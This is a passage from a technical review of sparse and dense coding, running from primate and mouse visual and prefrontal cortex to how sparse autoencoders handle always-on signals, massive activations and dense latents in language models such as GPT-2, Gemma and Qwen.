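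An animal can view only a limited number of images, so Karantzas and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call a digital twin, to predict each neuron's response to any image. They kept the neurons whose responses it predicted well (98% in V1 but only 52% in V4) and generated predictions for 1.2 million images. They measured the skewness of each neuron's predicted responses, which is high if a few images evoke much stronger activity than the rest. In both areas, neurons ranged continuously from those that responded strongly to very few images to those with graded responses to most of them.

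The less sparse neurons tended to have higher baseline rates. They fired even when the screen was plain grey, and natural images pushed their activity above or below that level. Karantzas and colleagues used the digital twins to find the images that should excite each neuron most and least. Many of the neurons fired more in response to one feature and less in response to another, and their activity varied roughly linearly between the two. The same coding appeared in the visual cortex of mice. A low rate in such a neuron is as informative as a high one, so a count of active neurons would miss the information carried by low rates.

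The results depend heavily on the digital twins, which are imperfect. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated with that of the recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. A twin can also be wrong about the extreme images it selects, because its training data contains few images like them.

High baseline rates also complicate the standard measurements of population sparseness. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, use a common measure based on how heavy the tails of the response distribution are. For the responses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $N$ neurons to one stimulus, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

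$$\text{Sparseness} = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^4}{(N-1)\,s^4} - 3.$$

A bell curve scores 0, and a population in which a few neurons respond far more than the rest has a positive score. If one neuron out of ten fires at 10 spikes per second and the other nine fire at 1, the score is 4.3. The score is the same whether the most active neuron changes with each stimulus or is always the same one. If it is always the same one, the population responds identically to every stimulus and carries no information about the stimulus.

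Lehky and colleagues distinguish these cases with a pseudosparseness index, which is the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli. It should be about 0 if each stimulus activates its own random set of neurons, and 1 if the pattern never changes. They applied it to existing recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex and found values from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's V1, the index was 0.78 for both natural images and simple gratings. The same V1 data would have counted as sparse under the conventional measure, with an average score of 3.0 for natural images.

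If the stimulus-dependent parts of the responses are uncorrelated, the index equals the share of variation across neurons that comes from fixed differences between them. An index of 0.78 would then mean that more than three-quarters of the variation comes from some neurons being more active than others. In Lehky and colleagues' model, the index depended mainly on how much the neurons' spontaneous activity varied.

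This undermines the conventional score as evidence for sparse coding, but it doesn't prove that the code is dense. A readout with access to each neuron's average rate could subtract it, and the remaining activity might still be sparse.

### The long tail of small dimensions

We can also describe a population by how many dimensions its activity uses. The activity's spectrum lists the variance along each principal component, from the largest (PC1) down.

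Stringer and colleagues measured the spectrum in mouse V1 in 2019, using recordings of about 10,000 neurons. The variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 1 (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*). Tatsukawa and Teramae later derived a similar value for complex inputs. Ordinary principal component analysis would mix the response to the images with random fluctuations, so Stringer and colleagues used a cross-validated version that counts only variation that recurs when the animal sees the same images again. Kong and colleagues applied the same method to 166 neurons in macaque V1 and also found an exponent close to 1, but that is too few neurons to show how far the pattern extends.

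Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, did a similar analysis in people using functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue rather than the firing of single neurons. Each participant had viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. The spectrum was consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude, from the first component to the thousands. The signals in later components are too weak to detect individually, so they averaged them in groups. They also matched brain activity across participants and found that many of the smaller dimensions were shared between people.

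A power law gives no natural cutoff for counting dimensions. The table shows how much of the variance the largest components would account for if a population had 10,000 components and followed the law exactly. Gauthaman and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.6 to their data. A different method was used to estimate the mouse exponent of 1, so the difference between the exponents doesn't show that the two species differ.

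| Components kept | Variance kept if α = 1 | Variance kept if α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 82% |
| 100 | 53% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 99% |

With an exponent of 1, someone who kept the 100 largest components would lose nearly half the variance. With an exponent of 1.6, they would lose only 4%, spread over the other 9,900 dimensions, and might conclude they had captured almost everything. In mouse V1, the later components carried finer details of the image, and a task that depends on those details could fail without them. Gauthaman and colleagues note that popular ways of comparing brain activity, such as representational similarity analysis, weight each dimension by its variance and so are mostly sensitive to the few with the most variance.

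The spectrum does not show whether a code is sparse. A signal that is 1 or −1 on every image has a variance of 1, and so does a signal that is 0 on 99% of images and 10 or −10 on the rest. A long tail could therefore come from many rare features, many weak signals that are always present, or both.

### How learning changes prefrontal cortex

The idea of mixed selectivity has been most influential in research on the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals follow rules. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tests what happens to mixed selectivity when animals learn a rule from scratch. Two macaques saw a colour, blue or green, followed by a shape, a square or a diamond. Only blue squares and green diamonds were followed by a reward, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted it. The animals only had to keep their eyes on the screen. As they learned the rule, they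 increasingly looked away early when no reward was coming.

Researchers recorded 376 neurons over four stages of learning. At first, the neurons responded to random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination, and a linear decoder could read out all three. By the last stage, the decoder was worse at reading colour and shape, but still as good at reading the combination that predicted the reward. It was also worse at reading the width of the shapes, which never mattered. The share of variance along PC1 rose from 47% to 58%. When the macaques later applied the rule to new stimuli, the activity for the new stimuli lined up with that for the old ones.

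Learning therefore made the code lower-dimensional. The neurons lost the mixtures that the task didn't need, but they still responded to a nonlinear combination of colour and shape, so their selectivity remained mixed rather than pure.

Mice show something similar in other parts of cortex. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), Kira, Safaai and colleagues trained mice to remember a black or white cue while running through a virtual maze, then turn towards the arm of the same colour. The correct turn depended on the combination of the remembered cue and the current view. Neurons that mixed the two emerged as the mice learned the task. They were most common in the retrosplenial cortex, which is involved in spatial memory, but some were in V1. The mixed neurons' activity was more informative before correct choices than before mistakes.

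The macaque result is also an example of a dense signal. Every trial is either a rewarded combination or an unrewarded one, so the direction that carries this distinction has a meaningful value on every trial. But the animals repeated a single task. In ordinary life, the same quantity might matter only occasionally, and the signal might then be sparse. The study shows how the population changed but not how any one cell did, because the electrodes moved between sessions and each stage sampled different neurons.

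### How the method affects the answer

The same experiment can make a neural code look sparse or dense, depending on what is counted. In *A sparse code for natural sound context in auditory cortex*, López Espejo and David (2023) recorded 1,724 neurons in five ferrets and used many combinations of sounds to test whether each neuron's response to a sound depended on the sound before it. The average neuron showed an effect in about 11% of the combinations, which makes the code look sparse. But 71.5% of the neurons showed an effect for at least one combination, so the code would look dense to someone who counted every neuron that was ever sensitive to context. With a fixed criterion for an effect, that count can rise but not fall as experimenters try more sounds.

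Percentages from different studies may also have different denominators. The 64% in the blinking experiment is a share of the granule cells that the software identified, while the 5.2% for tones is a share of the estimated total in view. As a share of the estimated total, the blinking figure is at least a fifth. If it is close to a fifth, the gap between the two experiments is about fourfold rather than twelvefold. The studies also used different tests for whether a cell responded, and Sylvester and colleagues counted only cells that fitted their model well, so their one-third excludes any cells that responded in other ways.

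Calcium imaging can blur activity over time. In zebrafish granule cells, Sylvester and colleagues found that the glow after a burst of activity faded with a time constant of about 1.7 seconds, so 55% of it remained after one second. Two cells that fired a second apart would therefore seem to be active together, and a code that was sparse at every instant could look dense. Giovannucci and colleagues measured responses in an 85-millisecond window, but calcium from slightly earlier activity could still have contributed. Calcium indicators can also miss single spikes, which could make a code look sparser than it is.

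The number of neurons also affects the sparseness score. With 66 neurons from macaque V1, Lehky and colleagues obtained average scores of 2.2 for gratings and 3.0 for natural images. With groups of ten neurons, the scores were −0.7 and −0.6. Small groups rarely include the few very active neurons that produce a high score. For groups of the same size, scores did not differ significantly between neurons recorded in one session and neurons recorded in several. The pseudosparseness index was much less sensitive to group size.

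The choice of stimuli had little effect in these V1 data. Each neuron's average activity was almost the same for gratings as for natural images, with a correlation of 0.99 across neurons. In the cerebellum, however, much of the disagreement may come from the difference between a tone heard at rest and a learned movement.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these measurements count active neurons rather than active directions. A rotation can change how sparse a code looks neuron by neuron, so the 5–10% of Kenyon cells that respond to an odour can't be used to estimate how many latents should be active on a token. The closest counterparts to latents in these experiments are directions that researchers found with a decoder, such as the one that separates rewarded from unrewarded combinations in prefrontal cortex. But researchers use labels to find those directions, whereas an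 SAE looks for rarely active directions without labels.

The causes of sparseness also differ. Thresholds and inhibition silence most Kenyon cells, but nothing equivalent acts on the residual stream, whose values can be positive or negative. Firing also uses energy in a brain, whereas the usual training of a language model includes no penalty on activity, and this difference could affect what the model learns. In *Learning shapes neural geometry*, small artificial networks trained on the macaques' task with such a penalty converged on a code in which the neurons responded strongly only to the combination that predicted the reward. Noise or the network's initial weights might lead to a similar code, however, so the lack of a penalty doesn't mean that a language model must use a dense one.

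Similar measurements in brains and artificial networks have given different numbers. Kong and colleagues calculated spectra for two networks that classify images. The exponents were well below 1, so fine details accounted for more of the variance in these networks than in V1. Training the networks to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image raised the exponents only slightly. Language models may differ from both V1 and these vision networks.

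Language models are much easier to measure than brains because researchers can read every unit exactly, on as many tokens as they like, without slow indicators or unidentified cells. They still have to choose the text, the threshold for counting a unit as active and the axes along which to measure activity. A language model could contain the same mixture as visual cortex, with some highly selective units and others that are active almost all the time. But an SAE is a biased way to look for this mixture because its training favours inactive latents.

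## How a sparse autoencoder represents a signal that is always on

An SAE either limits how many latents can be active on each token or adds a training penalty for active latents, so representing a signal that is always on uses up part of that limit or adds to the penalty on every token. This is worthwhile for a strong signal, but training leads the SAE to leave out a weak one most of the time. In some models, one direction is so strong that it also distorts the metrics researchers use to judge the SAE.

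### One direction, two latents

Suppose a model stores some quantity along a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$, so that each activation contains $s\mathbf{v}$. The value $s$ changes from token to token and can be positive or negative. Latents in standard SAE designs can't be negative, so no single latent can take the value $s$. The SAE can use two latents, one with direction $\mathbf{v}$ and one with direction $-\mathbf{v}$. If $s = 3$, the first has the value 3 and the second is off. If $s = -2$, the first is off and the second has the value 2, which contributes $2 \times (-\mathbf{v}) = -2\mathbf{v}$. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) object in *AbsTopK* that this splits one concept, such as male versus female, into two latents.

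One or the other of the two latents is active on every token. If $s$ is positive as often as negative, each has a density of 50%. In a TopK SAE with 32 slots, the pair always takes one slot, and ten such signals would leave 22 for everything else. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that pairs also double the number of dictionary entries each signed direction needs. In a dictionary with thousands of entries, this matters less than permanently losing a slot. Sun and colleagues found such opposite pairs in real SAEs.

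A single latent can replace the pair if $s$ has a lower limit. For example, if $s$ never falls below −5, the decoder bias can contribute $-5\mathbf{v}$ on every token and the latent can have the value $s + 5$. The latent still takes a slot on every token, and under an L1 penalty it is penalized more than a pair because its values are larger.

Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which allows latents to take negative values. It keeps the $k$ scores furthest from zero, whatever their sign, so one latent can represent both ends of a direction. In tests on four language models, it usually reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU. But it saves only the extra dictionary entry, and an always-on signal would still take one of the $k$ slots on every token.

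### How a weak signal disappears

A JumpReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on active latents, so it can leave a latent off when the signal is too small for the improvement in reconstruction to outweigh that penalty.

In an idealised example, suppose the penalty is 0.25 per active latent and $s$ follows a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to every other direction in use and $s$ is independent of everything else, so we can consider the two latents alone. Leaving both off adds $s^2$ to the loss. Turning one on removes that error but adds a penalty of 0.25. The loss is therefore lowest if a latent is active only when $s^2$ exceeds 0.25, that is, when $s$ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that a penalty per active latent leads to a hard threshold like this one.

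If $s$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, let $a = 0.5/\sigma$. The pair is then active on a fraction $2(1 - \Phi(a))$ of tokens, and the share of the signal's variance that is lost is

$$2\Phi(a) - 1 - 2a\,\varphi(a),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(a)$ is the area under it to the left of $a$.

| Variance of $s$ | Tokens on which the pair is active | Tokens on which each latent is active | Variance lost |
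|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 32% | 16% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 6% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 83% |

The model carries the signal on every token in all four rows, but in the last two, neither latent would count as dense by the usual 10% threshold. In the last row, each latent responds only to extreme values of $s$, so it looks like a rare feature to someone reading the text that activates it. The reconstruction contains none of the signal on the other 97.5% of tokens. A larger dictionary would not help, because the SAE already has the right two latents and the penalty keeps them off on those tokens.

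An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ has the same cut-off of 0.5, but it also shrinks every value that survives by 0.5. This raises the share of variance lost from 3% to 19% in the first row and from 83% to 95% in the last.

This example is illustrative rather than measured, and real signals may not follow a bell curve. Other latents whose directions overlap with $\mathbf{v}$ could also carry part of the signal. TopK has no fixed cut-off, so a weak signal is most likely to drop out when many other features are active and take up the slots.

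The example also assumes that $s$ averages zero. If it doesn't, the decoder bias can absorb the constant part, but a large constant can cause problems early in training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that coordinates with a large average relative to their variation shift each latent's initial scores by an amount that depends on how well the latent aligns with the mean activation. A latent that points away from the mean can start with scores so low that it never activates, in which case it is called dead. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead in SAEs for the language model GPT-2, but over 70% were in SAEs for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

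### Massive activations

Many language models also have signals far too large for an SAE to leave out of its reconstruction. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens. They call a single coordinate's value a "massive activation" if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive values were always in the same two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

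These massive values hardly depend on the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the same four to their average values instead, accuracy did not change, so the model seems to use them as constants. The massive values also attract attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that have these values.

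*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise and disappear. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they persist through the middle layers until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single channel in the input to the early block controls whether they appear.

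A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose that 1.4% of activations are 40 times as long as the rest and all point the same way, while the others point in many directions. The shared direction then accounts for about 96% of the variance, so it becomes the first principal component (PC1). *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result, that one direction dominates when the first token's activation is much longer than the others.

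In GPT-2, nearly all of PC1's variance comes from the first token of each text, so PC1 is not always a dense signal in the ordinary sense. But its large variance alone causes two problems for SAEs, and a dense signal with as much variance could cause them too.

### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 64 slots on the middle layers of ten language models, using several random starting points for each model. They ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much worse the model predicts the next token when they set a latent to zero in the reconstruction. They then checked whether each latent had a close match in another run, meaning a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

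Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had already found that only 30% of latents recurred between runs in an SAE with about 131,000 latents. In seven of the ten models, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents recurred less often than the others. One would expect them to recur more often, because the model's activity should constrain them most. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents recurred in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did.

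The reason is that a TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. The simplest is a latent that points along $\mathbf{v}$ and has the value $s$. But the SAE could also use two latents that each point 60° away from $\mathbf{v}$, on opposite sides:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = 0.5\,\mathbf{v} + 0.87\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = 0.5\,\mathbf{v} - 0.87\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. If both latents have the value $s$, the parts along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel and the sum is exactly $s\mathbf{v}$. Another run could use a different perpendicular direction or a different angle. If it uses the same angle but a direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, its latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those of the first run, so they don't count as matches. TopK does not favour any of these solutions as long as enough slots are free.

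Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 in this way. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run. In GPT-2, latents at least slightly aligned with PC1 filled about 63 of the 64 slots on tokens with massive activations. Some SAEs also had one or two latents that pointed almost directly along PC1, and these recurred in every run.

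Tiles seem important because removing one leaves part of another uncancelled. In the example above, removing $\mathbf{d}_1$ leaves $s\mathbf{d}_2$, which has an unwanted part along $\mathbf{u}$. The farther the latents point from $\mathbf{v}$, the larger their values must be and the more damage the removal does. If both latents are 80° from $\mathbf{v}$, removing one causes about eight times as much squared error as removing both. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In four of the most affected models, this caused 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent, even though the reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact. A high importance score can therefore reflect how one SAE happened to split a signal among its latents rather than what the model uses.

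### How a dominant direction hides other errors

The other problem concerns the fraction of variance unexplained. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The errors along PC1 and outside it are perpendicular, so the total is a weighted average:

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,E_{\text{outside}}.$$

In GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.85% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, so PC1 adds almost nothing to the total error. The SAE fails to explain 14.06% of the variance outside PC1, but that part is only 3.15% of the total variance. The total error is therefore about 0.0315 × 14.06% = 0.44%, which matches the measured value. As a result, the SAE appears to explain more than 99.5% of the variance even though it misses about a seventh of the variance outside PC1.

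| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B has by far the highest total error of these four, but outside PC1 it is better than the SAEs for Llama and Qwen. In Qwen, reconstructing PC1 alone would explain about 99.9% of the variance.

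This makes it easy to miss the loss of a weak dense signal. In GPT-2, completely losing a signal with 1% of the variance outside PC1 would add only about 0.03 percentage points to the total error.

### Penalising magnitudes or removing PC1

An L1 penalty favors one solution over the others. A single latent along $\mathbf{v}$ has a total value of $s$, while the pair at 60° has a total of $2s$ and therefore twice the penalty. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active latents and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. In ReLU SAEs with the original L1 penalty, 95–100% of the top 50 recurred in every model tested.

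The penalty made the solution more reproducible but did not reduce it to a single latent. Latents partly aligned with PC1 still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number rose from about 65 to 1,307. The right penalty strength can also depend on other training settings. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with gradient clipping, a penalty of the same strength switched off nearly all the latents, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

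Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. They then add the component back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives it. For an existing SAE, a simpler option is to leave its latents unchanged but exclude those aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01) from the importance ranking. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary.

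The table shows the percentage of latents that recurred in another run.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned latents | Top 50 after training without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
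| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Both methods raise the top-50 figure wherever it was low, and they can also make the ranking more useful. In one test, Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 latents to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time after they excluded PC1-aligned latents and 37.5% of the time after they trained without PC1. But when they trained classifiers on 20 latents to recognise properties such as sentiment or topic, removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

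Training without PC1 cut the reconstruction error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. This may be because PC1 takes up more slots in Qwen. On ordinary tokens, Qwen's standard SAE used an average of 27 of its 64 slots for latents at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with about three in GPT-2. A strong signal can therefore take up many more slots than the one in the idealised example. Part of the gain comes from the extra number that carries PC1, but Qwen kept 99% of its gain when Delisle and Tan removed one slot to compensate.

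### Where the problem is weak

Importance and reproducibility did not conflict in Pythia-70M or the two Gemma models, where the first principal component (PC1) held the smallest share of the variance. The conflict can also vary between layers of the same model. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recurred without any remedy.

Some models need only a simpler precaution, which is to leave out the first token of each text. This cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when ranking latents raised the top-50 figure from 5.5% to 70% without retraining the SAE. This would not work in every model, because without the first token PC1 still holds 92% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7% in Qwen.

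The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. Setting a latent to zero can produce an activation the model would never encounter. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each nonzero value with another nonzero value of the same latent. By this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even in the standard SAEs, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

Even in affected models, the conflict is limited to the top of the ranking. Across the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur. This is consistent with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, for which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. When they switched off random groups of latents, those that recurred in nearly every run mattered much more for reconstruction and prediction than those that almost never did. But tests on random groups reveal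 little about a few dozen unusual latents at the top of a ranking.

Many publicly released SAEs largely avoid the masking of errors, because their developers normalised the activations or because standard usage excludes special tokens such as the start-of-text token. In Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2–5% higher than the total error, but in the newer Gemma Scope 2 it was typically about twice the total error.

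Most of the disagreement between runs remained after Delisle and Tan removed PC1. Only 44–68% of latents in the whole dictionary recurred across runs, much the same as before. The SAEs also still failed to explain 11–28% of the variance outside PC1.

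## What the dense directions in language models do

The text that activates a dense latent often shows no obvious pattern, and researchers have disagreed about why. Dense latents could be artifacts of SAE training that match nothing the language model uses, or they could represent real dense signals. Researchers can safely remove artifacts, but removing latents that represent real signals hides part of what the model computes.

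### Early evidence for both views

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs they had trained with different settings on layer 8 of GPT-2. The same few latents appeared across the SAEs. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and was stronger later in the text. The next was active on about 35% and was strongest near the start of the text, excluding the first token. TopK probably cut off the lower values of both. A latent for repetitive text, such as lists of dates, was active on about 20% of tokens.

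Another latent, active on about 30% of tokens, marked the first token of each text, where its value was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. On other tokens it was much weaker and followed no pattern, and Gao and colleagues suspected that these weaker values were interference. If they were right, most of the latent's density was an artifact, because the real signal appeared only on first tokens, which made up 1.6% of the total in their 64-token texts.

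An SAE's settings can also produce dense latents. Gao and colleagues found many of them when they allowed 512 active latents per token in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. With that many active latents, an SAE can do well by learning the directions with the most variance and using them on most tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model in which 10.18% of latents were active on more than 90% of tokens. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, that would be about 1,600 latents.

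### Penalising dense latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, tried to train dense latents away. The usual JumpReLU penalty depends only on the sum of the latents' densities, so one latent active on 50% of tokens costs as much as 500 latents active on 0.1% each. They added a term that grows with the square of each density. If $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, the new penalty has the form

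$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the density at which the extra term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on half of all tokens costs six times as much as before, but one active on 0.1% costs only 1% more.

In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this removed nearly all the dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same L0. To score interpretability, the team had a language model write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict the latent's response to new text. When they weighted each latent's score by its density, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU ones.

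The interpretability score may improve only because the SAE has divided each dense latent into several rarer ones. With $p_0 = 0.1$, replacing a latent active on half of all tokens with ten that are each active on 5% cuts the penalty from 3 to 0.75 (before multiplying by $\lambda$), even if the ten together represent the same thing. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility and were unsure whether to remove dense latents at all. In an online discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, their write-up of the method, a reader objected that dense latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace. Splitting them would then move the SAE further from the model's own features while the interpretability score went up. A team member replied that this was "pretty plausible".

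### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set the part of every activation in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. It should have had about as many as the first if training produced them regardless of the data, so the result suggests that they come from the activations.

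As a control, an SAE was trained on activations with the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents removed, and it still learned many dense latents. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

This result is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from density itself, because the control matched the number of latents but may not have matched the variance they carried. The experiment also doesn't test whether each dense latent corresponds to a separate quantity in the model.

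Many individual dense latents probably don't correspond to distinct features of the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. One likely reason is that the sparsity penalty barely distinguishes between these sets of latents. Suppose two rare features have perpendicular directions. An SAE with latents halfway between those directions would need two active latents instead of one whenever either feature appeared, so the penalty favours the original directions. If both signals are present on every token, two latents are active either way, and the penalty favours neither choice.

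Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole dictionaries, where latents that differ between runs tend to lie in subspaces that recur. Most of those latents were rare and responded to surface details of the text, so the ambiguity is not limited to dense signals.

Gao and colleagues interpreted pairs of opposite dense latents as a training failure, suggesting that one latent cancels spurious activity in the other. That would require both to be active on the same token, but the workshop paper reports that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active on the same token as they are. We would expect this if each pair represents one signed quantity.

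To measure the pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos\left(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j\right)\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. If another latent is opposite in both, the two cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that the high scores came from opposite pairs. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. Denser latents also had higher scores in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma, and in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The number of dense latents can therefore be nearly twice the number of dense directions.

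### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues then looked for the function of dense latents in Gemma Scope, Google's set of JumpReLU SAEs, using the ones with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted them into six classes with automated tests:

| Class | Test | Where the class appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than ±0.4 with distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10, position in the whole text throughout |
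| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Mostly middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weights' length lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the output | 40% of dense latents in layer 25 |
| Alphabet | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | 20% of dense latents in layer 25 |
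| Meaningful-word | AUC above 0.75 when predicting its activity from the token's part of speech | Mostly early layers |
| PC1 | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with PC1 | Usually one opposite pair per layer |

Sun and colleagues tested for position information using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They measured each activation's projection onto a latent's direction rather than the latent's own value, because they expected the direction to encode position even when the latent was below its threshold. One latent tracked paragraphs, and adding extra line breaks did not disturb it, so the latent seems to follow real paragraph breaks rather than formatting.

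The alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token. One of them is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens in its list start with R. Others are much narrower, such as a latent for words beginning with "br" that is active on 0.6% of tokens. Only 21 of the 114 alphabet latents in layer 25 were dense.

The evidence for meaningful-word latents is weaker. Narrow categories such as verbs predicted the latents poorly, so Sun and colleagues combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category. This category predicted many dense latents in early layers with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. However, they chose it after seeing the others fail.

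Latents in the PC1 class are grouped only by their direction, and their function is unknown. The opposite pair may also be less common in other models. In five of their ten SAEs, Delisle and Tan found no single latent closely aligned with PC1, and tiles jointly reconstructed it instead.

Some dense latents are interpretable in a much larger model too. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten densest of 30 million latents in a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of parts of the model instead of reconstructing its own input. They could plausibly interpret six of the latents, including ones for commas, line breaks and places where a sentence could end. This surprised them, because a dictionary that large had ample room to split dense latents into latents that activate less often.

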